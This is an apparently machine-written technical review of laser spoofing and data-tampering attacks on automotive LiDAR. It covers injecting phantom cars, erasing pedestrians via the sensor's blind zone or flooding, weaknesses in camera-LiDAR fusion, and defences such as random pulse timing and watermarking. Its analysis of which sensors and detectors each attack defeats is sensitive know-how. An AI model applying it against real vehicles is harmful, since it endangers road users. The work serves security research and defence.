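# Spoofing and tampering attacks on LiDAR in self-driving cars, and watermarking as a defence

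## How a car sees with LiDAR, and where the data can be falsified

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing laser pulses reflected from surfaces. A self-driving car uses one or more LiDAR sensors to build a three-dimensional picture of the road and the objects on it. Security researchers have falsified this picture in published experiments. In spoofing attacks, they shone light into the sensor so that it recorded things that were not there. In tampering attacks, they changed the data after the sensor had measured it. Several defences are called watermarking, and the best known hides a secret pattern in the data so that later changes damage the pattern.

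LiDAR became well known in 2007, in a race for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The top three teams' cars each carried several LiDARs (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, 2020). The units were bulky and expensive then. In the first four months of 2026, carmakers in China fitted more than 1.3 million LiDARs to passenger cars, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026).

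### Timing an echo

The sensor fires a short pulse of infrared light, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into a distance. This is the time-of-flight principle:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, and $t$ is the time between firing and echo. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. For a car 40 m ahead, the round trip is 80 m, and the echo arrives after about 267 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

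A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, so a good scanner's 2 cm accuracy requires timing to within about 0.13 nanoseconds. If light reached the receiver 67 nanoseconds before the true echo and the sensor accepted it as the echo, the car 40 m away would appear to be 30 m away.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a study of signal-injection attacks, divides a typical sensor into one or more emitter-receiver pairs, a module that steers the beam, and a main board. A chip on the board works out when each echo arrived and how strong it was. Each echo the sensor registers is called a return and gives one measured point. A single pulse can produce more than one return, for example when part of the beam hits the edge of a road sign and the rest hits the wall behind it.

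The basic method does not check where the light came from. Li and Ibanez-Guzman note that strong sunlight, or the beams of other cars' LiDARs, can interfere with the return signal. Some newer sensors vary their pulses at random so they can recognise their own echoes, an idea known as a pulse fingerprint. Frequency-modulated LiDAR instead emits a continuous beam and compares the returning light with a reference copy. It measures speed as well as distance and suffers less from interference, but pulsed sensors still dominated the car market when Li and Ibanez-Guzman wrote.

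Echoes are also faint. Li and Ibanez-Guzman give an approximate formula for the power $P$ that reaches the detector from a surface at distance $r$. For any one sensor, whose efficiency and lens area are fixed, it comes down to a proportionality:

$$P \propto \frac{E\,\beta\,T}{r^2}$$

$E$ is the energy of the pulse. Because of the $r^2$, tripling the distance cuts the echo to a ninth. Eye-safety rules limit how far makers can compensate by raising the laser's power. The factor $\beta$ depends on the surface and the angle at which the beam strikes it, and $T$ depends on losses to fog, rain or dust. Anyone who controls a surface can therefore partly control the echo without touching the sensor.

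### From echoes to a point cloud

A narrow laser pulse measures only one direction, so the sensor needs a way to cover the rest of its view. Older designs spin a stack of laser beams through a full circle. Others steer the beam with a tiny mirror on a chip, or light up the whole view at once and record it on a grid of detectors, as a camera does. Solid-state sensors, which have no large rotating parts, last far longer than spinning ones but cover only a fixed part of the surroundings, according to *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

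The sensor measures the distance $d$ but takes the two angles from its own scanning mechanism: $\theta$ to the side and $\phi$ up or down. *PRI-Net* (2026) gives the conversion into coordinates:

$$x = d\cos\phi\cos\theta,\qquad y = d\cos\phi\sin\theta,\qquad z = d\sin\phi$$

An echo from 40 m away, 10° to the left and 2° below the horizontal, becomes a point 39.4 m ahead, 6.9 m to the left and 1.4 m below the sensor. If the scanner is mounted 1.73 m above the road, the point is about a third of a metre off the ground, perhaps on a bumper. The angles come from the scanner's own mechanism, so a false echo can only place a point somewhere along the direction the sensor is pointing at that moment.

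The set of 3D points from one scan is called a point cloud. Much of the research on attacks and defences uses KITTI, a set of road recordings that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe in *Vision meets Robotics*. They drove a station wagon around Karlsruhe in autumn 2011 with a 64-beam scanner on the roof, which made ten scans a second. An average scan holds about 120,000 points, each with three coordinates and a value for the brightness of the return, and takes up about 1.9 megabytes. The later nuScenes dataset, which *CrossLiDAR* (2026) summarises, used a 32-beam scanner that made 20 scans a second and recorded up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most 70,000 per scan.

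Very few of those points land on any one object. The beams spread apart as they travel, so the gaps between neighbouring points widen with distance, both horizontally and vertically. The number of points on an object therefore falls with the square of its distance, as does the strength of each echo.

KITTI's scanner shows how fast. Geiger and colleagues list its angular resolution as 0.09°, but that spacing would give about 256,000 directions per turn, twice the number of points they report. Their figure of 1.3 million points a second works out nearer 0.18° between neighbouring points on a beam. The 64 beams are about 0.43° apart vertically if they are evenly spread. For the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, the sums come out roughly like this:

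| Distance | Echo arrives after | Strength of each echo, relative to 10 m | Points on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 67 ns | 1 | 1,150 |
| 20 m | 133 ns | 1/4 | 290 |
| 40 m | 267 ns | 1/16 | 72 |
| 80 m | 534 ns | 1/64 | 18 |

These are upper estimates, since windows and dark paint return little light. Even by these estimates, a car at 40 m accounts for only about 0.06% of the scan. An attacker needs to falsify only a few dozen points to fake or erase it, and a defence has to detect a change that small.

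### From the point cloud to the brakes

The sensor sends its data over the vehicle's internal network to the driving computer. LiDAR data in KITTI's format would need about 150 megabits a second. The classic CAN bus, the shared wire that links a car's control units, carries only around one megabit a second, so LiDAR data normally travels over Ethernet. In *Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection*, Marazzi, Longari and colleagues (2024) write that on-board networks lack built-in security and that researchers have attacked them repeatedly over the past decade.

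The car's computer then runs an object detector, a learned model that finds cars, people and other objects in the point cloud. Many detectors first group the points into small cells and summarise each cell by features such as average height, brightness and density. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that this helps detectors cope with the volume of data. The detector outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a confidence score.

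Most advanced systems then combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, a step known as fusion. The nuScenes cars carried six cameras and five radars as well as their one LiDAR. Cameras recognise objects well but judge distance badly, and LiDAR has the opposite strengths. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), distinguish two main types of fusion. Early fusion merges the raw data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. Late fusion detects objects separately from each sensor's data and then matches the detections, counting a LiDAR box and a camera box as one object if they overlap enough.

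Sensor fusion can sometimes correct for falsified data from one sensor. But designers must set a rule for when the LiDAR data show an obstacle and the camera images do not, and Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can target this rule too.

After fusion, the software tracks each object from scan to scan, predicts where it will go, plans a path and issues commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in the point cloud can affect the braking, though it may also disappear before then. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks in *SoK* and stress that fooling one component is not the same as causing harm on the road. For example, a phantom car that appears in a single scan may never reach the planner.

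### Four places where falsehood can enter

An attacker can alter the scene before the sensor measures it. A mirror can deflect a pulse, a dark surface can absorb it, and an unusually shaped object can return points that the detector misreads. Misleading the sensor this way, without emitting any light, is called passive deception, and it can happen while the sensor is working as designed.

An attacker can also interfere with the light on its way to the receiver. In laser spoofing, the attacker sends their own pulses into the sensor so that it records false points or misses real ones. Passive deception instead changes what the car's own pulses hit.

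The sensor's electronics and software turn echoes into points, and altered software can change the points before they leave the housing. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) built and tested such malware in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. An attacker can also intercept a scan on the network between the sensor and the computer and alter or replace it. Attacks in the sensor's software and on the network are both data tampering, because the change comes after the sensor has measured the light. Replay is a special case of the network attack in which the attacker resends genuine old data as if it were current.

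In any of these places, an attacker can aim for injection, which adds points or objects that are not there, or removal, which makes real ones disappear from the data. (Marazzi and colleagues use "injection" only for a wholly fabricated scan.) Not every attack fits neatly into one of these places. Zhang and colleagues describe one that used electromagnetic interference, rather than light or a change to software, to disturb several components of a LiDAR.

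Attackers at each of these points face different difficulties. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that a network attacker needs access to the network, which cryptographic protection can block. A laser spoofer needs precise aim and timing and must keep the light on the sensor throughout, which is hard when the target is moving. Someone who plants an object depends on where the car drives. Malware in the sensor requires access only once, at the factory or through a later update. Their ranking of these obstacles is plausible, although it favours the attack they study themselves. They also developed their malware in a closed test environment with technical help from the vendor, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could install it.

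### Unaltered, genuine, true

In security engineering, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since its creation, as in the *data integrity* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. It has authenticity if it came from its stated source, which is the core of NIST's *authenticity* entry. Neither definition requires the data to match the world. Under an industrial security standard reprinted on IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* page, integrity concerns whether values stay constant, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. A point cloud can therefore have both integrity and authenticity without being true, meaning that it matches the road at the moment the car acts on it.

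A scan's integrity, authenticity and truth can each fail while another holds. If a laser spoofer creates a phantom car and nobody alters the data after the sensor records the false echoes, the scan has integrity and authenticity but is false. A scan that a device on the network fabricates and sends as if it came from the LiDAR has integrity, because it arrives unaltered, but it is not authentic. If someone deletes the 72 points on the car ahead from a genuine scan, the scan loses its integrity, although the remaining points did come from the sensor. A scan also loses its integrity if a compromised unit rounds every coordinate to the nearest centimetre, but its picture of the road is still true for practical purposes.

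Replay attacks are difficult to detect because the data is genuine. For example, an attacker could record a scan of an empty junction and resend it half a minute later, when a cyclist is crossing. The scan is unaltered and was accurate when the sensor made it, so the receiver needs proof that the data is recent as well as authentic.

A message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, can establish the data's integrity and authenticity from the moment the sensor computes the tag. A data watermark, the secret pattern hidden in the points' coordinates, aims to protect much the same part of the data's path. Neither can detect an attack that alters the scene or the light before it reaches the sensor. Software signatures have the same limit. Hallyburton and Pajic observe that a valid signature on a sensor's program proves where the program came from, but a malicious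 program signed at the source passes every check.

### What a defence assumes, and how often it is wrong

A threat model states what an attacker can reach, knows and wants, and which attacks are out of scope. Marazzi and colleagues assume an attacker who is already on the car's network, can pose as the LiDAR and understands the object detector. They exclude attacks that only cut off communication. Hallyburton and Pajic assume nearly the reverse, with a secure network and a compromised sensor. A defence that works under one threat model may fail under the other. In the scheme of Marazzi and colleagues, the LiDAR adds the watermark, so if malware altered the points before that step, the false scan would carry a valid watermark.

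The false alarm rate, the share of untouched data that a defence wrongly reports as attacked, also matters. At ten scans a second, a car produces 36,000 scans an hour, so a 1% rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per thousand hours of driving would require a rate of about 3 in 100 million.

Attacks are also rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose one scan in a million is attacked, and a defence catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. Then only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If false alarms were independent, requiring three alarms in a row before the car reacts would cut them to roughly one in 28 hours, but would delay the reaction by two scans, or 6 m of travel at 108 km/h. They probably aren't independent, because whatever confuses a defence in one scan, such as a wet road or a glass façade, is usually still there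 a tenth of a second later.

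## Adding objects that are not there

An attacker can make the object detector report a car that does not exist by using a laser to inject enough false points in a suitable arrangement. Five studies published between 2015 and 2022 progressed from producing a few false echoes in a laboratory to producing false cars that agreed with the camera image. In all five, researchers fired lasers at real sensors, but they obtained most of their success rates on a computer, by adding false points to recorded road scans, so those rates are weaker evidence about real roads than they seem.

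### Why the sensor accepts the light

After each pulse, a LiDAR detects echoes for a fixed time. For Velodyne's VLP-16, a spinning 16-beam sensor with a range of 100 m, this window is 667 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 100 m and back. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that the sensor attributes any echo in this window to the pulse it has just fired. It ignores light that arrives between the end of the window and the next pulse. This keeps the echoes of successive pulses apart.

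But any pulse of the right wavelength that enters the receiver during the window can become a point. It does not need to be very strong, because true echoes are faint and the attacker's beam goes straight to the lens. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes such false signals as indistinguishable from legitimate ones. Many sensors keep only one return per direction, as the VLP-16 does in two of its three modes, so a false echo can replace the true one.

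The light must also arrive while the receiver is facing the attacker, which limits how wide a false object can be. A VLP-16 turning 20 times a second rotates by only 0.0048° during a 667-nanosecond window, so its receiving angle could in principle be very narrow. Shin and colleagues estimated that the angle is actually about 2°, some 400 times wider. Makers cannot simply narrow it, because that would also make the receiver less sensitive.

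The simplest way to inject points is to catch the sensor's pulse and send it back late. If the attacker is at distance $d_a$ and adds a delay $\delta$, the false point appears at

$$d_{\text{false}} = d_a + \frac{c\,\delta}{2}$$

Since $\delta$ cannot be negative, a relayed pulse cannot produce a point closer than the attacker. Suppose the attacker is 12 m away and wants a point at 8 m. The attacker's light would have to reach the sensor 53 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, but the sensor's pulse takes 40 nanoseconds to reach the attacker and the reply takes another 40. The attacker can get light there in time only by predicting the next pulse.

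### False walls, then ten points

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues presented the first of these attacks in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2015. They placed an ibeo LUX 3, a four-layer scanner with a range of 200 m, one metre from a wall. When they sent its pulses back with added delays, copies of the wall appeared at 40, 50 and 70 m. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues report in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that the attack produced at least 200 false points.

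The LUX 3's own software for classifying and tracking objects labelled the false walls "Unknown big" and occasionally "Car", but did not track them reliably. Within half a second, it had treated one false wall as three new objects. Petit and colleagues gave no success rate and worked only indoors.

They could not place anything closer than 20 m. They blamed a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, which they equated with 20 m. By the formula above, 64 nanoseconds adds only about 10 m because the delay covers a round trip, so it seems to explain about half of the 20 m.

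Shin and colleagues overcame the distance limit on a VLP-16. The sensor fired identical pulses at regular intervals, so an attacker who had detected one pulse could time fake echoes of later ones. With their equipment 12 m from the sensor, they made points appear between the two. The attack depended on that regularity, and in 2017 they found no LiDAR whose specification mentioned a randomised pulse shape.

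Shin and colleagues never got more than ten false points, in a row about 2° wide. They argued that even this was dangerous, because 2° at 55 m is 1.9 m, roughly the width of a car, and 55 m is the braking distance from 60 mph. The argument has some merit, because the VLP-16's beams are 2° apart, or 1.9 m vertically at 55 m, so a real car at that distance would also return at most one row of points. But they had no object detector to test the row on, so they could not show whether software would have reported a car.

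### Why blindly added points failed

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried this on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They first improved the laboratory attack on the VLP-16 and produced about 100 false points across all 16 beams and 8° horizontally, of which about 60 were stable.

The researchers then merged false points into road scans that Baidu's team had recorded in Sunnyvale, California. They used the patterns from Shin's experiments and their own, which they placed at 100 different angles around the car. They also generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each, between 4 and 6 m ahead. Apollo reported no false obstacles.

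The most likely reason is that the patterns looked too little like a car. At 5 m, a patch 8° wide covers only 0.7 m, well under half the width of a car, and a real car that close returns far more points. Apollo also divides the scene, viewed from above, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell, which is about 23 cm across if the grid extends 60 m in every direction. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle, and the software discards cells and clusters whose scores are too low. Points scattered at random evidently did not produce enough high-scoring cells in one place.

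Cao and colleagues therefore had a program search for positions and heights of the false cluster that raised the network's score. This was a white-box attack, meaning that they assumed full access to Apollo's software. They limited the search to what they had measured in the laboratory, and counted an attack as successful if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead. A standard optimisation method often got stuck and succeeded 18.9% of the time on average. Starting it from many different positions raised the average to 43.3%, and with 60 points it reached about 75%.

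That 75% comes from 300 scans out of one 30-second recording. At ten scans a second, this is nearly every scan in the recording, and neighbouring scans were almost the same. The figure shows that the attack could work on that street, but it is weak evidence about other streets.

So few points sufficed partly because the software could group them with genuine reflections from the road surface. In one successful attack with 20 false points, Apollo's "obstacle" contained 283 points, and the other 263 came from the road. A grid seen from above keeps only a summary of the heights in each cell, so the ground can end up as part of an object. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground points before detection.

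They also fed the altered scans to Apollo's simulator, where the car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. That deceleration, about 1.2 g, is more than most road cars can manage. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as planned, so the test showed that Apollo planned a stop, but not how a real car would have braked.

### Why sixty points could pass for a car

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that a car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points in KITTI's recordings and spans about 15°. They wanted to know why Apollo had detected a car from 60 points within 8°, and whether other detectors would too.

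They explain that a real car returns few points when it is far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, so a useful detector has to recognise cars in both cases. But it should not accept so few points as a car a few metres ahead with nothing in the way, since a real car there would return many more.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and PointRCNN, which works on the points directly. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved them to 5 to 8 m ahead, without the objects that had hidden them. They did the same with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away. All three detectors still reported every car, and the confidence score changed by less than 10% for nearly all of them.

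This is persuasive because the moved points came from real cars and nobody had tuned them to any detector. Sun and colleagues trace the failure to two design features. The networks respond mostly to local patterns, so they don't link a partly hidden car to the object hiding it. They are also designed to recognise a car wherever it is, which makes them insensitive to whether the number of points is plausible for the distance. In one example, 38 points in a strip about half a metre wide, 6 m ahead, made all three detectors report a car.

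Sun and colleagues tested a black-box attack, which an attacker could carry out without any access to the detector. They took the points of partly hidden cars, or generated similar ones from a computer model of a car, and inserted them into about 15,000 KITTI scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and above 80 points the success rate levelled off at around 85%. By contrast, they used Cao's method to optimise 20 patterns against Apollo 5.0, one of the three, and all 20 failed on the other two.

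Blind injection did not always fail, though. Sun and colleagues recorded false points from a real VLP-16, without shaping them to fool a detector, and these worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other detectors. The complete failure that Cao and colleagues saw with such points therefore can't be generalized beyond the Apollo version they tested.

As Sun and colleagues trained PointPillars and PointRCNN, both detectors became more accurate on ordinary scans but easier to fool. Training them on scans that contained false cars lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but accuracy on the hardest real cars, many of them partly hidden, dropped by over 10%. The detectors apparently could not learn to reject false partial cars without missing some real ones. Sun and colleagues built two defences, CARLO and SVF, which check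 for the missing information about which objects hide others.

### Matching the camera

All of these detectors used LiDAR alone. If a camera also covers the road, a false car in an empty lane will not appear in its image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps. Against three widely used fusion methods (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD), the earlier kind of attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. A fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on untouched scans.

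Hallyburton and colleagues exploited a remaining weakness in camera-LiDAR fusion. A single camera image gives the direction and apparent size of a car but not its distance. The box around the car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. False LiDAR points anywhere in that region line up with the car in the image, even if they are well in front of or behind the actual car.

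For example, a car 1.8 m wide at 25 m covers about 4° of the view, and at 32 m the same 4° is 2.3 m across. In one simulated case, Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 randomly placed points, centred 7 m behind a car that was 25 m away and had 238 genuine points. Despite having far fewer false points than genuine ones, Frustum PointNet placed the car at the false points and no longer detected it at its true position. That method assumes one object per camera box, so accepting the false one meant dropping the real one. Hallyburton and colleagues left it to future work to explain why false points are so effective in the empty space behind a car.

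Random clusters of false points worked about as well as points that traced the outline of a car, as Sun's had, so the attack needed less precision than researchers had assumed. The attacker only had to know roughly where a real car was.

Hallyburton and colleagues ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors, three of them LiDAR-only, and tested Apollo separately in a simulator. For each car in KITTI's validation scans, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. They called nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 m "attackable" on every detector. The average minimum number of points needed for a successful attack was generally below 20.

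The 100% is the share of cars for which at least one combination of number and distance worked, whereas the rates of Cao and Sun measure how often an attack worked. An attacker on the road cannot try every combination on the same scan. If each of 60 combinations had a 5% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, at least one would work 95% of the time. The real outcomes are certainly not independent, and many combinations did much better than 5%, particularly against distant cars.

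### Real lasers and recorded scans

Hallyburton and colleagues also tried the attack on a real VLP-16 with a real car in view. They moved a cluster of false points smoothly towards and away from the car, then repeated the test while the car was moving. The sensor and the attacking equipment stayed still throughout. They described five road situations in which the attack might arise, judged three feasible with the technology of the time, and demonstrated two.

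The table separates what each group fired at a real sensor from what its detector received.

| Study | Real sensor | False points on the real sensor | Detector and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues | ibeo LUX 3 | 200 or more | The sensor's own tracking software, live | "Unknown big", sometimes "Car"; no rate |
| Shin and colleagues | VLP-16 | 10 | None | No detection test |
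| Cao and colleagues | VLP-16 | About 100, of which 60 stable | Apollo, with points merged into recorded scans | About 75% with 60 points |
| Sun and colleagues | VLP-16 | Up to 200 | Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, with points merged into KITTI | Over 80% above 60 points |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | VLP-16 | Small clusters; simulations assumed up to 200 | Seven detectors, with points simulated in KITTI | Nearly 100% of cars at 15 to 40 m attackable |

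Of the experiments in the table, only Petit's had a detector working live on a sensor under attack. In the experiments of Cao and Sun, the road scans came from a 64-beam scanner and the false points matched what a 16-beam VLP-16 had registered indoors, so no single sensor recorded both the road and the false car. Cao and colleagues expected the attack to work on 64-beam scanners too because the design is similar, but warned that an attacker could not cover more vertical angles on them than on a 16-beam sensor.

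The evidence for the shapes is weaker still, because Sun and colleagues fired only two shaped patterns at the real sensor, one with 140 points and one with 47. When copied into KITTI scans, these patterns succeeded in 87.7% of cases on Apollo 5.0, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN. These rates are high, but they come from two patterns repeated over thousands of scans, so they are less certain than the decimals suggest. The equipment could place points only to within about 10 cm, which corresponds to a timing error of two thirds of a nanosecond.

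Sato and colleagues criticise the injection studies from 2019 onwards more broadly for assuming that an attacker could produce a chosen pattern of points, when none of them measured how well this works on a real sensor. When they tested nine LiDARs, the assumption held only on the VLP-16. Four of the five studies in the table used that sensor, a first-generation car LiDAR that fires in a predictable rhythm. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or add a pulse fingerprint. The success rates from 2019 to 2022 are therefore best read as historical results that show what the detectors of the time would accept if the sensor registered the injected points.

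Nobody in these studies aimed a laser at a LiDAR on a moving car. Cao et al., Sun et al. and Hallyburton et al. all name this as a limitation.

The earlier limits of 60 and 200 points came from the equipment, and researchers soon passed them. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reports physically injecting up to 4,200 points, using lasers to produce chosen shapes, and tests the attack on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. With that many points, an attacker no longer has to exploit the fact that detectors accept cars made of few points. Sun and colleagues had warned that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in a physically plausible arrangement, a detector would have no way to tell the fake object from a real one, and braking would be the safer response.

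Some more recent attacks do not need a false object. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject points that change from scan to scan to mislead the software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. The vehicle can then misjudge where it is even if it correctly detects the cars around it. Earlier attacks of this type often failed in city streets and indoors, where many genuine features help the matching, but this one succeeded there much more often.

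## Hiding objects that are there

The lasers that make a detector report a car on an empty road can also remove a real car or pedestrian from the point cloud. Researchers have shown two ways to do this. One places false points so close to the sensor that the system discards them, and the true points are lost too. The other floods the sensor with pulses that overpower the true echoes, so it registers each point at a random distance. Flooding gives the attacker less control, but it works on many newer sensors that resist carefully shaped false objects.

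### False points in the blind zone

Early attempts to hide objects achieved little. In 2017, Shin and colleagues blinded a LiDAR with a strong continuous beam, but Sato and colleagues note that this hid only a metal plate about 40 cm across, for less than four seconds. Other researchers simulated adding random points around a real object, which works only on detectors that such points can confuse.

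The attack in *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) removes an object's points before the data reaches a detector, using two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. First, most spinning car LiDARs keep only the strongest return in each direction by default. Second, the sensor and the software that processes its data discard points closer than a minimum distance, because very close measurements are inaccurate and often come from rain or the car's own roof. The VLP-16 discards anything within 40 cm, and Apollo's default setting for that sensor extends this to 90 cm.

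If a strong false echo seems to come from very near the sensor, the sensor keeps it instead of the weaker true echo. The system then discards the false echo for being too close, so no point remains in that direction.

An echo from 40 cm away returns after 2.7 nanoseconds, so the attacker has to predict the next pulse, as they do when injecting points closer to the LiDAR than they are. The attack therefore depends on the LiDAR firing at regular intervals. It is otherwise easier than injecting a false car, because the injected points can be at any distance inside the zone and the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector.

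Cao and colleagues also removed points when they set the VLP-16 to record two returns per direction, or only the last one. They explain that their fake echoes were strong enough to be the only ones the sensor registered. This explanation is rather brief, given that a true echo from farther away arrives later, so the last-return setting ought to keep it.

### From a laboratory to walking pace

Indoors, the attack reliably cleared a sector 45° wide, at 80 points per degree, or about 3,600 points. The width $w$ that a cleared angle $\Delta\theta$ covers at distance $d$ is

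$$w = 2d\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$$

so 45° covers 3.8 m at a distance of 5 m, and 5° is enough to cover 1.7 m, nearly a car's width, at 20 m.

An attacker can hide an object by removing only some of its points. Cao and colleagues took 100 cars and 100 pedestrians from KITTI and deleted points in widening sectors. Removing a car completely took a 24° sector on average, but PointPillars stopped detecting it at 6° and Apollo at 15°. Removing a pedestrian completely took 8°, but PointPillars failed at 2° and Apollo at 3°.

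Systems that also used a camera were still vulnerable. With 15° cleared, the fusion method Frustum-ConvNet detected 8% of cars, down from 72%, and AVOD detected 6%, down from 82%. Autoware, another open-source driving system, detected 1%, down from an already poor 44%. Its fusion method accepts an object only if the LiDAR box and the camera box overlap by at least half. When the LiDAR box disappears, the camera's detection has nothing to match, so the system drops a car that is still visible in the image.

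The most quoted result, 92.7%, comes from an outdoor test in which the researchers drove a car with a VLP-16 on the roof towards a traffic cone, starting 5 m away, at about 5 km/h. At least 90% of the cone's points disappeared in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%. These rates seem to count individual scans, and at ten scans a second such a drive yields at most 36. A small robot carrying the sensor towards a pedestrian at 0.1 m/s gave similar figures, 95.9% and 85.4%. The tests show only that the attack can follow a sensor moving at walking pace or slower over a few metres.

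Cao and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator at up to 32 km/h, assuming that every point in the attacked sector disappeared. Removing the points in a 5° sector made the car hit a pedestrian or a stationary vehicle, even when the obstacle was missing for only 40% of the drive. An obstacle that reappears at distance $d$ is too close to avoid if $d < v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration. (The paper reverses this inequality, evidently by mistake.) At 32 km/h, with hard braking of 7 m/s², the threshold is 5.6 m.

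This kind of removal leaves an empty sector, which a defender can look for. At least one beam normally hits the road or a building in almost every direction, so a direction with no points is suspicious. Cao and colleagues raised an alarm for any gap wider than 1°. The check detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, and raised no alarm on 99.98% of about 7,480 untouched KITTI scans. A 0.02% false alarm rate would still mean about seven false alarms an hour, and the estimate rests on one or two falsely flagged scans.

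### Nine sensors

Cao and colleagues attacked only the VLP-16, while Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs with ranges from 9 to 300 m. Three were first-generation Velodyne models (VLP-16, VLP-32c and VLS-128), which spin and fire on a fixed schedule. The other six, released between 2019 and 2021, were the Leddar Pixell, Ouster OS1-32, Intel RealSense L515, Livox Horizon, Hesai XT32 and RoboSense Helios 5515. These six included spinning sensors, sensors that steer the beam with small mirrors, and one that lights up its whole view at once.

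Five of the newer models randomly vary the time between pulses, and the XT32 adds a pulse fingerprint instead. Makers introduced both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also affect attackers. The table gives results for the six sensors without fingerprints on which Sato and colleagues counted points. Percentages are shares of the points within the angle that the attack reached.

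| Sensor | Firing times | False points injected | Points removed via the blind zone | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Regular | 6,523 | 6,621 (97%) | 5,358 (78%) |
| VLP-32c | Regular | 9,711 | 9,711 (83%) | 8,778 (72%) |
| Helios 5515 | Random | 3,203 | Not possible | 4,108 (25%) |
| Horizon | Random | 19,182 | Not possible | About 19,200 (80%) |
| L515 | Random | 321 | Not possible | About 206,000 (91%) |
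| OS1-32 | Random | 28 | Not possible | 28 (44%) |

For the last four sensors, the injection figures are counts of false points whose distances the researchers did not control. The Horizon registered three times as many false points as the VLP-16, but they formed no shape. The researchers could not choose a shape on the VLP-32c either, despite its regular timing, because it fires two lasers at once and its false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

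Two of the low figures have causes unrelated to timing. The OS1-32 uses an unusual wavelength, and the researchers could not obtain a strong enough laser for it. This protection would weaken if more makers adopted that wavelength and such lasers became common. Helios has a vertical field of view of 70°, about twice the usual, and the attack reached only the middle of it. In that band, where cars and pedestrians appear, flooding removed about as large a share as on other sensors.

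Cao and colleagues found that their attack weakened with distance and in daylight, and at 10 m outdoors it removed fewer than 1,000 points. With better optics, Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,500 points at the same distance in daylight. The earlier limit therefore probably came from the equipment, so it is weak evidence that distance protects a LiDAR from attack.

### Why random timing stops shapes but not floods

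With random timing, the sensor fires earlier or later than the attacker expects. Each nanosecond of error moves a false point by 15 cm, so an error of 100 nanoseconds moves it by 15 m. Because the error differs from pulse to pulse, the points of a false car scatter along the sensor's lines of sight. Random timing also defeats the blind-zone attack, which must be timed to within a few nanoseconds.

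Sato and colleagues simulated this by inserting a car up to 14 m ahead in KITTI scans. Without random timing, five detectors detected the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With the timing variation of the five randomised sensors, each detector's average fell to between 16% and 34%.

The simulation probably makes random timing look somewhat more protective than it is. The intervals measured on Horizon vary over a range of about 300 nanoseconds, so an attacker who aims for the middle is wrong by at most 150 nanoseconds, or 22.5 m. The simulation allowed errors of up to 45 m, twice what the paper's formula gives.

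Training data also mattered. PointPillars trained on nuScenes reported every false car, however badly smeared. It would report a car from as few as ten points, so random timing could do little to protect it.

In a flooding attack, the attacker sends pulses faster than the sensor fires, each stronger than the true echo. At least one false pulse arrives during each measurement, and the sensor records it as the echo. The attacker doesn't know, or need to know, when the sensor fired. The measured distance is already random, so randomising the firing time doesn't prevent the attack.

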